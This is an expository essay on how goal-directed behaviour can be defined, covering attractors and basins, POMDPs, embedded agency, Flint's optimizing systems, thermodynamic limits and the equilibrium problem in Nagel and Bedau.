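# Formal definitions of goal-directed behaviour and the problems of embedded agency

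## What is a goal-directed system, and what changes when the agent is inside its world?

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour tends toward a particular outcome even when circumstances change. Examples include people, animals, and machines such as thermostats and heat-seeking missiles. For a long time such systems were hard to reconcile with physical science, because a goal lies in the future and causes come before their effects. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have tried to define goal-directedness in ordinary causal terms. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, begins by setting aside vitalism, conscious intention and backward causation as unnecessary for such a definition.

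A second body of theory concerns what an agent should do, given its goal. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers all use it, and they usually model the agent as separate from the world it acts on. Real agents are physical objects inside that world, and the usual theory has trouble accounting for this.

Most people would say that a person building a house has a goal and that a marble rolling in a bowl has none, and they would hesitate over a thermostat. Yet all three processes end in a predictable condition and return to it after a disturbance. The thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below 20 °C and off when it gets warmer than that, so the room warms up again after someone opens a window. The marble, let go near the rim of the bowl, rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom, and does so again if someone flicks it. The builder works from a drawing for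 several months and replaces a wall that a storm has knocked down.

Scholars disagree about which systems are goal-directed. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, counts a woodpecker hunting for grubs but not a pendulum returning to rest, and considers such cases easy to classify and hard only to explain. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, also exclude a ball at the bottom of a pit, because reaching and keeping a goal state takes a continuing supply of energy. They contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which uses the same wind and can zigzag against it. They count thermostats as goal-directed, with the reservation that human designers imposed the goal. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, accepts the ball as a weak case and the builders as a strong one, with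 no sharp line between them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, also places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on one scale of agency, and asks what exactly increases along it.

### States, attractors and perturbations

The mathematics of dynamical systems provides the first vocabulary for such cases. A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule for how each state changes over time. A state must include enough information for the rule to determine what comes next. For the marble, that means position and velocity, since a marble at the bottom of the bowl may be at rest or moving. *Go with the flow*, a textbook chapter by Mainieri, Cvitanović and Spiegel, treats each state as a point in an abstract "state space", so that a changing system traces a path through that space, called its trajectory.

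A small example, which Flint uses, is a computer program that finds the square root of two. The state is one number, x, the program's current guess. At every step the program applies this rule:

new x = x − 0.004 · x · (x² − 2)

When x is positive, the guess goes up a little if its square is less than 2 and comes down if its square is somewhat more than 2. The trajectory 1, 1.004, 1.00798 and so on rises slowly towards 1.41421…, where the bracket equals zero and the guess stops changing.

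The square root of two is an attractor of this system. An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from every nearby state and then does not leave. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, an entry in an online reference work on systems theory, adds that the set must contain no smaller set of the same kind, since otherwise the entire state space would qualify. A guess of exactly 0 also never changes under the rule, but 0 is not an attractor, because a guess of 0.01 moves away from it. An attractor can also be a whole cycle of states, such as the regular swing that a clock's pendulum settles into from any starting position.

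The negative root, −1.41421…, is an attractor of the same program, so the starting point matters. All the starting states from which the system ends up at a given attractor make up its basin of attraction. Principia Cybernetica Web compares attractors to lakes, and basins to the areas of land that drain into them. For the program, every guess between 0 and about 15.8 leads to the positive root, and the corresponding negative guesses lead to the negative one. Guesses larger than about 22.4 overshoot by more at every step and never settle. In between, a step can throw the guess across zero, and which root it reaches depends on exactly where it began. (Flint puts every number the computer can store in the positive root's basin, which is too generous, though the argument does not depend on it.)

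A perturbation is a change to the system's state made from outside its own rule of change. Suppose someone pauses the program and overwrites the current guess with 5. The next step lowers it to 4.54, later steps lower it further, and the program finishes with the same answer as before. If the person writes −3 instead, the guess has left its basin and the program finishes at the negative root. Few programs can recover even from the first kind of change; a web server whose variables someone overwrites mid-task will probably crash or return nonsense. Many physical systems don't recover either. Flint gives the example of a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a small push. If someone moves one of the balls rolling on a billiard table, they all come to rest in different places.

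In these terms, the marble has an attractor at the bottom of the bowl, and the room, heater and thermostat together have one in a narrow band of temperatures around 20 °C. Levine imagines wiring the same thermostat to an air conditioner. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further. The system no longer tends toward 20 °C, even though the thermostat is unchanged.

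Heylighen treats a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium. This condition excludes the marble, which comes to rest at equilibrium.

### Observations, actions and policies

Theorists use a second vocabulary to describe how an agent chooses what to do, because knowing that a building site tends toward a finished house does not help a builder decide what to do next. An agent receives observations and chooses actions. Everything else is its world, or environment, which is in some state at each moment. Theorists call this a hidden state because the agent can seldom see it directly. Observations give the agent partial and sometimes misleading evidence about that state. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's next action based on its past observations and actions. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent is said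 to prefer.

The thermostat easily fits this scheme. Its observation is a temperature reading, its actions are "on" and "off", its policy can be written in one line, and a suitable utility function would fall as the room's temperature moves away from 20 °C. Whether someone has left a window open is part of the hidden state.

The standard way to combine these elements is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from six ingredients:

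- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action;
- a reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward for taking an action in a state;
- a set of observations;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The agent's task is to maximise its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Levine defines the task more generally. Let τ be a complete course of events, including hidden states, and let u(τ) be its utility. The agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of u(τ). Adding up rewards is one way to define u.

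Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how an agent can handle hidden states with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the agent recognises it on arrival. The other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way; a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The agent initially assigns probability one third to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal.

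That failure is informative because an agent that had started in square 2 would probably have reached the goal. Before the agent looks, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. Seeing no goal rules out square 3, and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now probably in square 4 and should turn round. These four numbers are its belief state, which summarises everything in its past that bears on where it is.

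The method works because the agent begins with what the paper calls "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". The agent's list of possible states always includes the true one, and its probabilities for moving and seeing are the real ones. The method also idealises the agent by treating it only as a location in the corridor. Its memory and computation take up no squares, and nothing that happens in the corridor can damage them.

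### Alexei and Emmy

Philosophers and AI researchers call an agent Cartesian, or dualistic, if it is separate from its world and connected to it only by fixed inputs and outputs. The word "Cartesian" refers to Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the example of Alexei, a Cartesian agent playing a video game.

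Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can treat the game as a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images, so he can compare what different presses would produce and choose the one with the best result. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is outside the game and nothing in it can change how he thinks. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment, is a formal version of Alexei.

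The idealisation is often harmless. It works for a chess program as long as nobody interferes with the computer. But it does not describe Emmy, who is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she models and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of her situation.

1. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. Alexei can compare the results of different inputs to a function. Emmy has no function, only a world with her in it, and the action she takes is one more fact about that world. Since she will take just one, it is unclear what it means to call it better than the others.
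2. It is smaller than its world. Emmy cannot store a fully detailed model of her surroundings. The agent in the corridor reasoned by listing the possibilities and striking out those that did not fit what it saw. Emmy cannot write down even one complete possibility to begin with.
3. It can reason about itself and change itself. Emmy may find ways to think better, and she then needs some assurance that the improved Emmy will still pursue the goals she has now.
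4. It consists of the same kind of parts as the rest of the world. Emmy cannot treat herself as an indivisible atom, and her parts may come to work against her. If she sets up a process within herself whose only aim is to make money for some larger project, it may favour plans that make the money and wreck the project.

The four difficulties overlap, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to rearrange. A world much larger than Emmy may also contain exact copies of her, which would make it unclear which actions count as her output. The way Kaelbling and colleagues set up the corridor problem excluded all of these difficulties.

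### Where the two vocabularies meet

Flint describes builders sealed in a chamber with food, beds, materials and a blueprint for a house, and treats everything in the chamber as one physical system. Left alone, the system tends toward arrangements of matter that include the finished house. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them in the morning. Flint thinks the description should not divide the system into an agent and its surroundings. A growing tree, for example, has no part that does the optimising while another part undergoes it. Flint suggests that insisting on such a division is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

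This way of talking makes choice hard to describe, because choosing means comparing alternatives and a deterministic dynamical system has exactly one future from each state. Someone who knew the chamber's complete state and its rule could say which wall the builders will put up next, but the rule doesn't include another wall they could have put up instead.

A POMDP does supply alternatives, because every action is available in every state and the transition function specifies what each would lead to. But the theorist has to decide beforehand what is agent and what is world, and the formalism provides no way to make that decision. The choice is somewhat arbitrary even for the thermostat, because the temperature sensor could be part of the agent or part of the room that the agent observes.

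A theory of embedded agents has to show how to identify the agent within a physical system that has no labels, and then explain how that agent can weigh options when it follows the same dynamics as everything around it. Flint hopes that starting from whole systems will avoid the difficulties that Demski and Garrabrant describe. This may work for the first task, but a test for whether a system converges on a target doesn't explain how an agent inside it weighs options. For example, a builder in the chamber who plans tomorrow's work has to predict how much timber will be left and how tired she will be, and her plan will affect both.

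## Can a goal be defined as an attractor?

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a target state.

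With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow turned this into a general account in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They look at an object only from the outside, at what affects it and what it does to its surroundings. Its behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition where the object has a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands are not moving toward any final condition, even though its maker had a purpose.

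Rosenblueth and his co-authors propose negative feedback as the mechanism, in which the object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and miss. The researchers saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills.

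Philosophers took up the subject in the same decade, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) attributes partly to the spread of such machines through industry. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) traces this work from the 1943 paper through Sommerhoff in 1950 to the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1977. Sommerhoff wanted one account that covered human agents, organisms without intentions, and inanimate systems. Nagel shared this aim and thought the alternatives failed. Defining goals by intentions would leave out a tadpole growing into a frog, since nothing in the tadpole resembles a wish. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined goals by an inner program, usually genetic, that encodes the endpoint. Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows such a program and has no goal, and that people recognise goal-directed processes without inspecting any program. Okasha reasonably rejects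 the second objection, because how people recognise a thing need not be what makes it that thing.

Nagel's own view relied on two signs. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts to events that would otherwise keep it from the goal. The standard example is a mammal's blood, which stays about 90% water. In Bedau's description, the kidneys remove more water after the animal drinks, and the muscles release more water into the blood after the animal sweats.

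### Heylighen's derivation

Heylighen lists five features that earlier writers used to define goal-directedness: plasticity, persistence, negative feedback, concerted action, and equifinality (many starting states lead to the same final state). Heylighen argues that all five follow if a goal is an attractor, and the argument needs only the concepts of basins and perturbations. The full definition also requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium.

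A basin is a set of starting states that lead to the same attractor, so equifinality follows directly. Trajectories from different parts of the basin take different routes to the attractor, which is plasticity. The system also shows persistence, because if a perturbation moves it to another state in the basin, it still heads for the attractor. Nagel's two signs therefore both follow from the fact that every state in the basin leads to the attractor. Concerted action arises because the state of the blood system includes what the kidneys and the muscles are doing, and only certain combinations of these belong to the attractor. The parts therefore end up coordinated without any one of them directing the rest.

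Negative feedback takes a short calculation. Suppose a single number x becomes f(x) at each step, and x* is a point that the rule leaves unchanged. Let e be the error, x − x*. For small errors,

next e ≈ f′(x*) · e

where f′(x*) is the slope of f at x*. If the slope lies between −1 and 1, every step leaves a smaller error than before, and x* is an attractor. The change at each step opposes the error and is proportional to it, as negative feedback requires.

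However, the formula leaves out the signal. By feedback, Rosenblueth and his co-authors meant a signal from the goal that the object responds to, but a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl satisfies the formula without one. They also distinguished an amoeba, which follows whatever it reacts to, from a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be. Both converge on their target, so the attractor alone does not tell them apart. *A Matter of Time* (2026) raises this objection to attractor accounts in general, arguing that a system can compensate for perturbations and return to a state that keeps it alive without anticipating anything. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, a study of simulated patterns that repair themselves, adds that the attractor shows that a pattern returns, but not how it returns or which regions do what.

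### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint came to almost the same definition from computer science. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one with a basin of attraction and, within it, a smaller set of target configurations. From any starting point in the basin, the system tends to move into the target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system must also be physically complete, so it includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever is being optimized.

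A target set is looser than an attractor in the strict sense. A valley with two low points has two attractors, but Flint can treat both points as one target set. Similarly, cutting branches off a growing tree changes its final shape, but Flint includes every full-grown shape in the target set.

Flint compares such systems in three ways:

- *Robustness* is the number of ways in which one can perturb the system, and how strongly, before it stops tending toward its target.
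- *Duality* is the extent to which one can separate a part that does the optimizing from a part that undergoes it.
- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as good at getting there.

A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom if its position or speed is changed, but the system is robust to little else. A cube put in the ball's place would stay where it was. The system has no separate engine, and no microscopic change will give the ball a new resting place. A robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom will lift it over a barrier that someone puts across the slope. But a single wrong bit in the robot's memory may disable it, and a reversed sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the top of the hill. Adding the robot therefore makes the system more robust to some changes and more fragile to others. It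 also makes the system dualistic, because the robot is a separate engine, and easy to retarget.

The tree is more robust than either, since it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. It has no separate engine. Retargeting it is possible but laborious, because changing the shape of its leaves would require rewriting the DNA in all of its cells at once.

Flint denies that a billiard table with moving balls is an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all stop. But this depends on which states count as the target. The states in which every ball is at rest also form a set, very small compared with the set of states in which balls are moving, and friction brings the table into it after any nudge. If all full-grown trees can form one target set, it is hard to see why all motionless tables can't. The definition needs some restriction on target sets besides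 small size, and Flint doesn't supply one.

Some goals have no target set. Richard Ngo, commenting on the essay, gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and will try to go faster from any state. Flint meets the same difficulty with a person making money, whose bank balance has no upper limit, and describes that case in terms of a continuous gradient. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* also allows for such goals by letting a goal be a function that ranks states, so that control means continually improving the state. This is a sensible extension, but a system that keeps improving without limit is not approaching an attractor.

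### How large is the basin?

Flint's program for finding the square root of two is small enough to analyse exactly. At each step, it replaces its guess x with x − 0.004 · x · (x² − 2). This rule comes from minimising the function (x² − 2)², which is zero at the two roots and positive everywhere else. The function's slope is 4x(x² − 2), and each step subtracts a thousandth of that slope from the guess.

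The slope of the rule itself at √2 is 0.984, so each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. The program needs about 143 steps for each further decimal place, and about 1,300 to reach its stopping accuracy from a first guess of 1.

The speed of correction matters when disturbances keep coming. Suppose someone adds 0.001 to the guess after every step. The program's corrections and the person's additions balance at about 1.47, so the guess stays a little above the goal for as long as the interference lasts. Heylighen's derivation of persistence covers one disturbance followed by time to recover. Under constant disturbance, a system can stay well inside its basin without ever reaching its attractor.

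The limits of the basin follow from writing the rule as

new x = x · (1.008 − 0.004x²)

The bracket is positive when x² is below 252, so a guess with magnitude below about 15.87 keeps its sign and converges to the root on its own side. Beyond that, the bracket is negative and the guess jumps across zero. Once x² exceeds 502, at a magnitude of about 22.4, the bracket's magnitude is greater than 1, so each jump lands further from zero than the last.

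| Starting guess | Next guesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | stops at once and reports 0 |
| 15 | 1.62, 1.616, … | 1.41421… |
| 20 | −11.8, −5.3, … | −1.41421… |
| 22 | −20.4, 13.5, … | 1.41421… |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, −225, … | crashes within ten steps |

The basin also depends on the step size. If the program moved by a hundredth of the slope, it would remove 16% of the error at each step near the root, but guesses above about 7.2 would diverge. With a step size above 0.125, √2 is no longer an attractor, because each correction near it overshoots by more than the previous error. The guess then swings back and forth, like the hand of the patient with the glass. The function to be minimised is the same in all these cases, so someone who knows what a system is for must still compute its basin or find it by testing.

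A wide basin also doesn't prove that a program is searching. A program that just replaces any initial guess with 1.41421 succeeds from 0 and from 23, where Flint's program fails, so it is the more robust of the two under the definition. The researcher John Wentworth raised a related problem in the comments on Flint's essay. A program that finds a minimum by algebra in one step seems to be an optimizer, but it doesn't approach its target gradually. Another reader answered that it does qualify, since it overwrites a memory register that could have held anything. Wentworth replied that the same is true of every deterministic program with an output.

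For most systems, nobody can compute the basin. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) worked with Lenia, a simulation in which one fixed rule updates a grid of cells and some patterns hold together and glide across it like small creatures. The rule is completely known, but there are far too many states to check, so the researchers tested a sample. They took four creatures and, at each point of the body in turn, placed a three-by-three patch of cells from which no information could reach the other cells. Depending on where the patch was, the creature regained its shape, died, or turned into something else.

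A creature that regained its shape often moved off in a new direction that depended on where the patch was. Its attractor is therefore a family of states, with the same shape in every position and facing every direction. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality. Large turns came only after long recoveries in which the body became badly distorted, close to the edge of the basin. This helps explain the researchers' first observation, made when they released the creatures among larger blank regions. Three of the four tended to turn away, although nobody had designed them to avoid anything, and the fourth usually died on contact.

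This is good evidence that basins can explain purposeful-looking behaviour in some detail, but weaker evidence that the creatures have avoidance as a goal. Cool and colleagues remark that the creatures were not guaranteed to turn away from the blank region. With other rules, the same kind of recovery could have sent a creature into it.

### Closed systems and shrinking volumes

Flint mistakenly gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating loop of states that attracts the states around it. A satellite does not return to its old orbit after a push, as Flint correctly says elsewhere in the essay. The push only moves it to a nearby orbit, which is just as lasting. A pendulum clock does have a limit cycle, because friction removes any extra swing and a spring or weight restores lost swing.

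The satellite is typical of closed systems in one respect. In classical mechanics, the exact state of a closed system consists of the position and momentum of every particle. Take any region of this state space and follow all the states in it forward in time. The region may stretch and fold, but its volume never changes. This is Liouville's theorem. For a single position q and momentum p, with energy H(q, p), the laws of motion are

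dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

and the rate at which a small region expands, relative to its size, is

∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p = ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0

Suppose every state in a basin B has moved into a target set T after some time. The states keep their total volume as they move, so T must be at least as large as B. But the definition of an optimizing system requires T to be smaller. Weakening the definition so that the system only *usually* reaches T does not help much. If T has a thousandth of the volume of B, at most one in a thousand of the starting states can be in T at any given moment. A closed system with a complete description therefore has no attractors of the kind the definition requires.

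A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl has an attractor when it is described by q and p alone, but not when the description is complete. Textbooks model the settling by adding a friction term, so that for a marble of unit mass dp/dt = −kq − cp. The same sum is now −c instead of 0, and volumes shrink by a factor of e^(−ct). If c is 0.1 per second, a region of states loses half its volume about every seven seconds. But friction stands for collisions with the molecules of the bowl and the air, which q and p leave out. In a description that included those molecules, the lost volume would reappear as greater variety in their motion.

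*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) reaches the same conclusion using entropy, which measures how many detailed states a system might be in. When many starting states lead to one goal, the system's entropy falls, and one can no longer tell from the final state where it began. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the lost information must have gone somewhere outside the system. Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that works a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. Wherever the molecules started, they all end up on the left, so the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking. The demon's memory now records where the molecules came from, so the total entropy of the gas and the demon stays the same even though the entropy of the gas alone falls.

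To keep working, a demon must at some point clear its memory, which takes at least a few times 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. Samengo concludes that anything that reaches its goal repeatedly needs a kind of metabolism: it must absorb order and expel disorder, as an animal cell takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat.

Samengo also holds the converse, that one can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. This is much harder to accept, because it would let us ascribe a goal to the gas too. The first half of the argument does not depend on this converse.

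This applies directly to Flint, who asks for a physically closed system and describes trees and computers as arrangements of atoms. One reader of the essay objected that no closed physical system fits the definition, using the example of fungal spores in a sealed container of dirt and air, where entropy rises as the mushroom grows. Flint's essay discusses a related worry, that any sealed chamber will eventually exhaust its power source and decay into a uniform gas, so strictly speaking nothing tends toward its target forever. Flint does not find this serious, because people say that a thermostat regulates a house without mentioning the heat death of the universe. The essay suggests two possible amendments, either assuming an outside source of power or saying that the system tends toward its target up to some time limit.

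The time limit solves the problem of decay but not the problem of Liouville's theorem, which holds at every moment. Adding a power source alone is not enough, because entropy also has to be able to leave the system. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, proposed supplying both a power source and somewhere for the entropy to go. This works, but the system is then no longer closed.

A closed system can still converge for a while, as the marble does, if we describe it less finely by grouping its exact states into larger ones such as "marble at the bottom, bowl slightly warm". Many of these coarse states can then lead into one, provided that the final one is large enough to hold all the exact states that arrive. In the long run, however, a closed system ends up in the largest coarse state, and Principia Cybernetica Web accordingly gives a simple thermodynamic system just one attractor, the state of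 maximum entropy. Flint does not count the universe's drift toward that state as optimization, or only as an extremely weak case, because nearly all possible configurations of the universe are already close to it. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, similarly concludes that optimization can only be temporary in a system whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space.

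Under the attractor definition, we can't say whether a system has a goal until we have chosen which variables to track and where the system ends. This objection does not refute the definition, since temperature also belongs to coarse descriptions and is still a legitimate physical quantity.

### Goals that depend on history

A coarse description also needs its own rule for how states change. If two exact states both count as "marble near the rim", but one leads to the bottom and the other leads over the edge, the coarse state does not determine what comes next. In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, Butterfield (2012) says that the two levels mesh when each coarse state does determine the next, and uses this idea to build increasingly realistic models of goals. In the simplest model, which resembles a thermostat, the rule sends every state into one fixed coarse state, the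 goal.

People's goals can change with experience. Someone who has been ill after eating oysters may stop looking for them. Butterfield therefore makes the goal a function of the entire past of an individual and its environment, so two individuals in the same present condition can have different goals if their pasts differ. At each step, an individual moves to a random coarse state unless it has reached its current goal, in which case it stays there for good. Butterfield also requires that once an individual attains a goal, its later goals agree with it. If the random moves are varied enough, every individual eventually reaches its goal, and the goal is again an attractor.

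This requires a larger state. A dynamical system's next state must depend only on its present one, so the present state has to include a record of the past, or at least whatever traces of it affect the goal. Barandiaran and Rama handle change differently in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They treat an organism's goals as transient attractors in its patterns of sensing and moving, linked as means and ends to the organism's own self-maintenance. Such an attractor can disappear once the goal is achieved, as the attraction to food does after a meal.

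Butterfield acknowledges that the model leaves out steering, and says the model would not deserve the name "control" or "learning" without rules that reduce the distance to the goal. With a hundred coarse states, all equally likely at each step, an individual would take a hundred steps on average to reach the goal state by chance. It would then stay there, so the goal would be as much an attractor as it is for an individual that heads straight there.

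## What separates pursuing a goal from settling into equilibrium?

A marble in a bowl passes both of Nagel's tests for goal-directed behaviour. It shows plasticity because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistence because it returns there after a flick. A pendulum hanging in a draught passes them too. Nagel admitted that if such cases counted, "well nigh all processes" would have goals and the concept would be superfluous. Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes them the equilibrium problem. The condition can't exclude everything that returns to a steady state, because the system that keeps a mammal's blood at 90% water does this too, and everyone wants to count it as goal-directed.

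Bedau has a second reason for not simply counting the marble as goal-directed. A faulty system can be just as plastic and persistent as a working one. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C has a sensor that reads ten degrees too low. The room settles at 30 °C and returns to 30 °C after someone opens a window. By Nagel's two tests, 30 °C is the goal, so the tests don't reveal the fault.

### Nagel's extra condition and its repairs

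Nagel's remedy, which came from Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables be independent: within limits, any value of one had to be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. When a hen pecks at a grain, the positions of the grain and the beak are independent, because no law of nature would stop the hen from always pecking an inch to the left. With the marble, gravity and the shape of the bowl tie each displacement to one particular restoring force. It is unclear which variables the requirement covers, so Bedau works through the possible readings.

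On the simplest reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. This rules out an ideal pendulum, but it allows one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature, because temperature is independent of gravity. It also allows a pendulum hanging from a balloon, where air pressure affects the altitude and so the pull of gravity on the bob. Yet neither pendulum has a goal. The same problem arises with almost every real pendulum, since its string stretches or its bob wears away.

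Requiring both independent variables to be restoring forces, like the kidneys and the muscles in the blood system, would rule out temperature and altitude, but it would not rule out every pendulum. If someone puts a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob, gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob back, yet the pendulum is not pursuing a goal.

Requiring the two forces to be *coordinated* would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles. Each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood, and they coordinate with each other no more than gravity and magnetism do. This is awkward for Nagel, who used the blood system as a model case.

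A fourth version requires the forces that disturb the system to be independent of the forces that restore it. This correctly excludes all the pendulums, but it also excludes every system that succeeds in correcting disturbances. If D is the disturbance and R is the system's response, persistence means that R comes to equal −D. Independence would mean that any R could occur with any D, which is possible only if the system has stopped correcting disturbances.

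Nagel's last version, a response to criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, makes an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the link between them comes from how the machine is built. Bedau replies that if someone shatters the bowl, displacing the marble no longer produces a force toward the centre, so the bowl's power to restore the marble also came from how it was built. One could also turn the bowl upside down, which would make the marble roll away from the centre, much as the room's temperature moves away from 20 °C when Levine wires the thermostat to an air conditioner.

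Bedau also considers Robert Van Gulick's proposal that the causal link between disturbance and response in goal-directed behaviour must not be simple and direct. Bedau replies with a counterexample, a pendulum for which this link is very indirect. It hangs by a rubber band from another pendulum in a gravity-free chamber, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The rubber band's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

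These are counterexamples to the six conditions as stated. They can't show that every condition of this type will fail, but all six depend on the number of variables or causal links and leave out what the system needs to keep going.

### Does a goal have to be good for something?

Bedau himself attributes the difference to value. The marble's return to the bottom need not benefit anything, whereas hunting for grubs benefits the woodpecker and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

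Bedau imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. The animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In a second example, people set a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as it would in any other bowl, but it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau infers that the benefit makes the difference. A benefit, for Bedau, must be good for a thing that has interests of its own, whatever anybody else wants from it. Water is good for a plant, but the continual flow of water that sustains the vortex in a draining bath isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

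The test is flawed because it changes two things at once. When the marble becomes an organ, its behaviour begins to benefit the animal, but the marble also joins a loop in which its position affects the animal's muscles and the muscles move the bowl. Bedau anticipates a similar objection and replies that a complicated solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without having any goals. But a solar system has no such loop, so the comparison doesn't show whether the loop or the benefit makes the difference.

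A better control would keep the loop and remove the benefit. One example is a robot that balances on two wheels, with a marble and bowl as its sensor, and is still running in a warehouse years after its owners went bankrupt. It is no use to anybody, yet it seems to have the goal of staying upright. Bedau answers in a note that value is only a necessary condition, and that it may be enough if a suitable person believed or intended the system to be of value. The robot's designers presumably did, but then its goal depends on their intentions, which are among the things a theory of goals was meant to explain. An animal has no designer, so its goals would have to depend on its real interests, and Bedau leaves the question of which things have interests, and why, to a theory of value.

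Bedau is right on the narrower point that the same marble can make the same movements inside a goal-directed system or outside one. A description of those movements alone therefore can't establish whether the marble is part of such a system.

### Fitting in with the rest of the system

One way to take account of the surroundings without mentioning value is to ask how a behaviour fits with everything else the system does. Busseniers and colleagues adopt a definition that requires a system to reach the same result under a variety of circumstances, and to do so coherently with the rest of its dynamics, so that its parts work together. A woodpecker starts searching for grubs when it is hungry, breaks off when a hawk appears and stops when it has eaten enough. The marble only rolls, so it has no other behaviour for the rolling to fit with.

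Goals of this kind are *implicit* because they consist in a pattern of causes and effects, and nothing in the system has to represent the final state. An *explicit* goal must be represented, so it can be something that no process could ever converge on, such as the perpetual motion machines that people have spent years trying to build. With this distinction, researchers can study what a woodpecker's behaviour is directed at before they know what goes on in its brain.

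Coherence is a vague solution to the equilibrium problem, though. A thermostat does only one thing, so it seems to fail the test along with the marble, unless its heater and sensor count as different parts working together. Then one would have to explain why gravity and the magnet don't also count as parts working together.

### Working against equilibrium

Heylighen's condition, that the attractor must be far from equilibrium, is easier to apply. Principia Cybernetica Web explains that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, while a goal-directed system must actively intervene to reach and keep a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. A house at 20 °C in winter constantly loses heat and goes cold if the heater runs out of fuel, whereas the marble stays at the bottom without any fuel. One can therefore test for the difference by cutting off the energy supply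 and seeing whether the state lasts.

This criterion classifies the marble correctly, but it also counts too many other systems as goal-directed. A candle flame regains its shape after a light puff of air and lasts only as long as the wax. A hurricane also needs a constant supply of energy. So does a pendulum clock, and Rosenblueth and his co-authors denied that a clock has a goal. Bedau's absurd pendulum qualifies too. It swings in a chamber without gravity, where an electromagnet powered by a waterfall pulls the bob back until the waterfall runs dry.

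### Systems that maintain themselves

Theorists of autonomy also ask whether the flame maintains the conditions that keep it going. A cell does this by making the membrane that holds its contents together and the enzymes that control its reactions, and by replacing them as they break down. According to *A Matter of Time*, flames, vortices and convection cells do not produce or repair the constraints that sustain them, and so are not autonomous.

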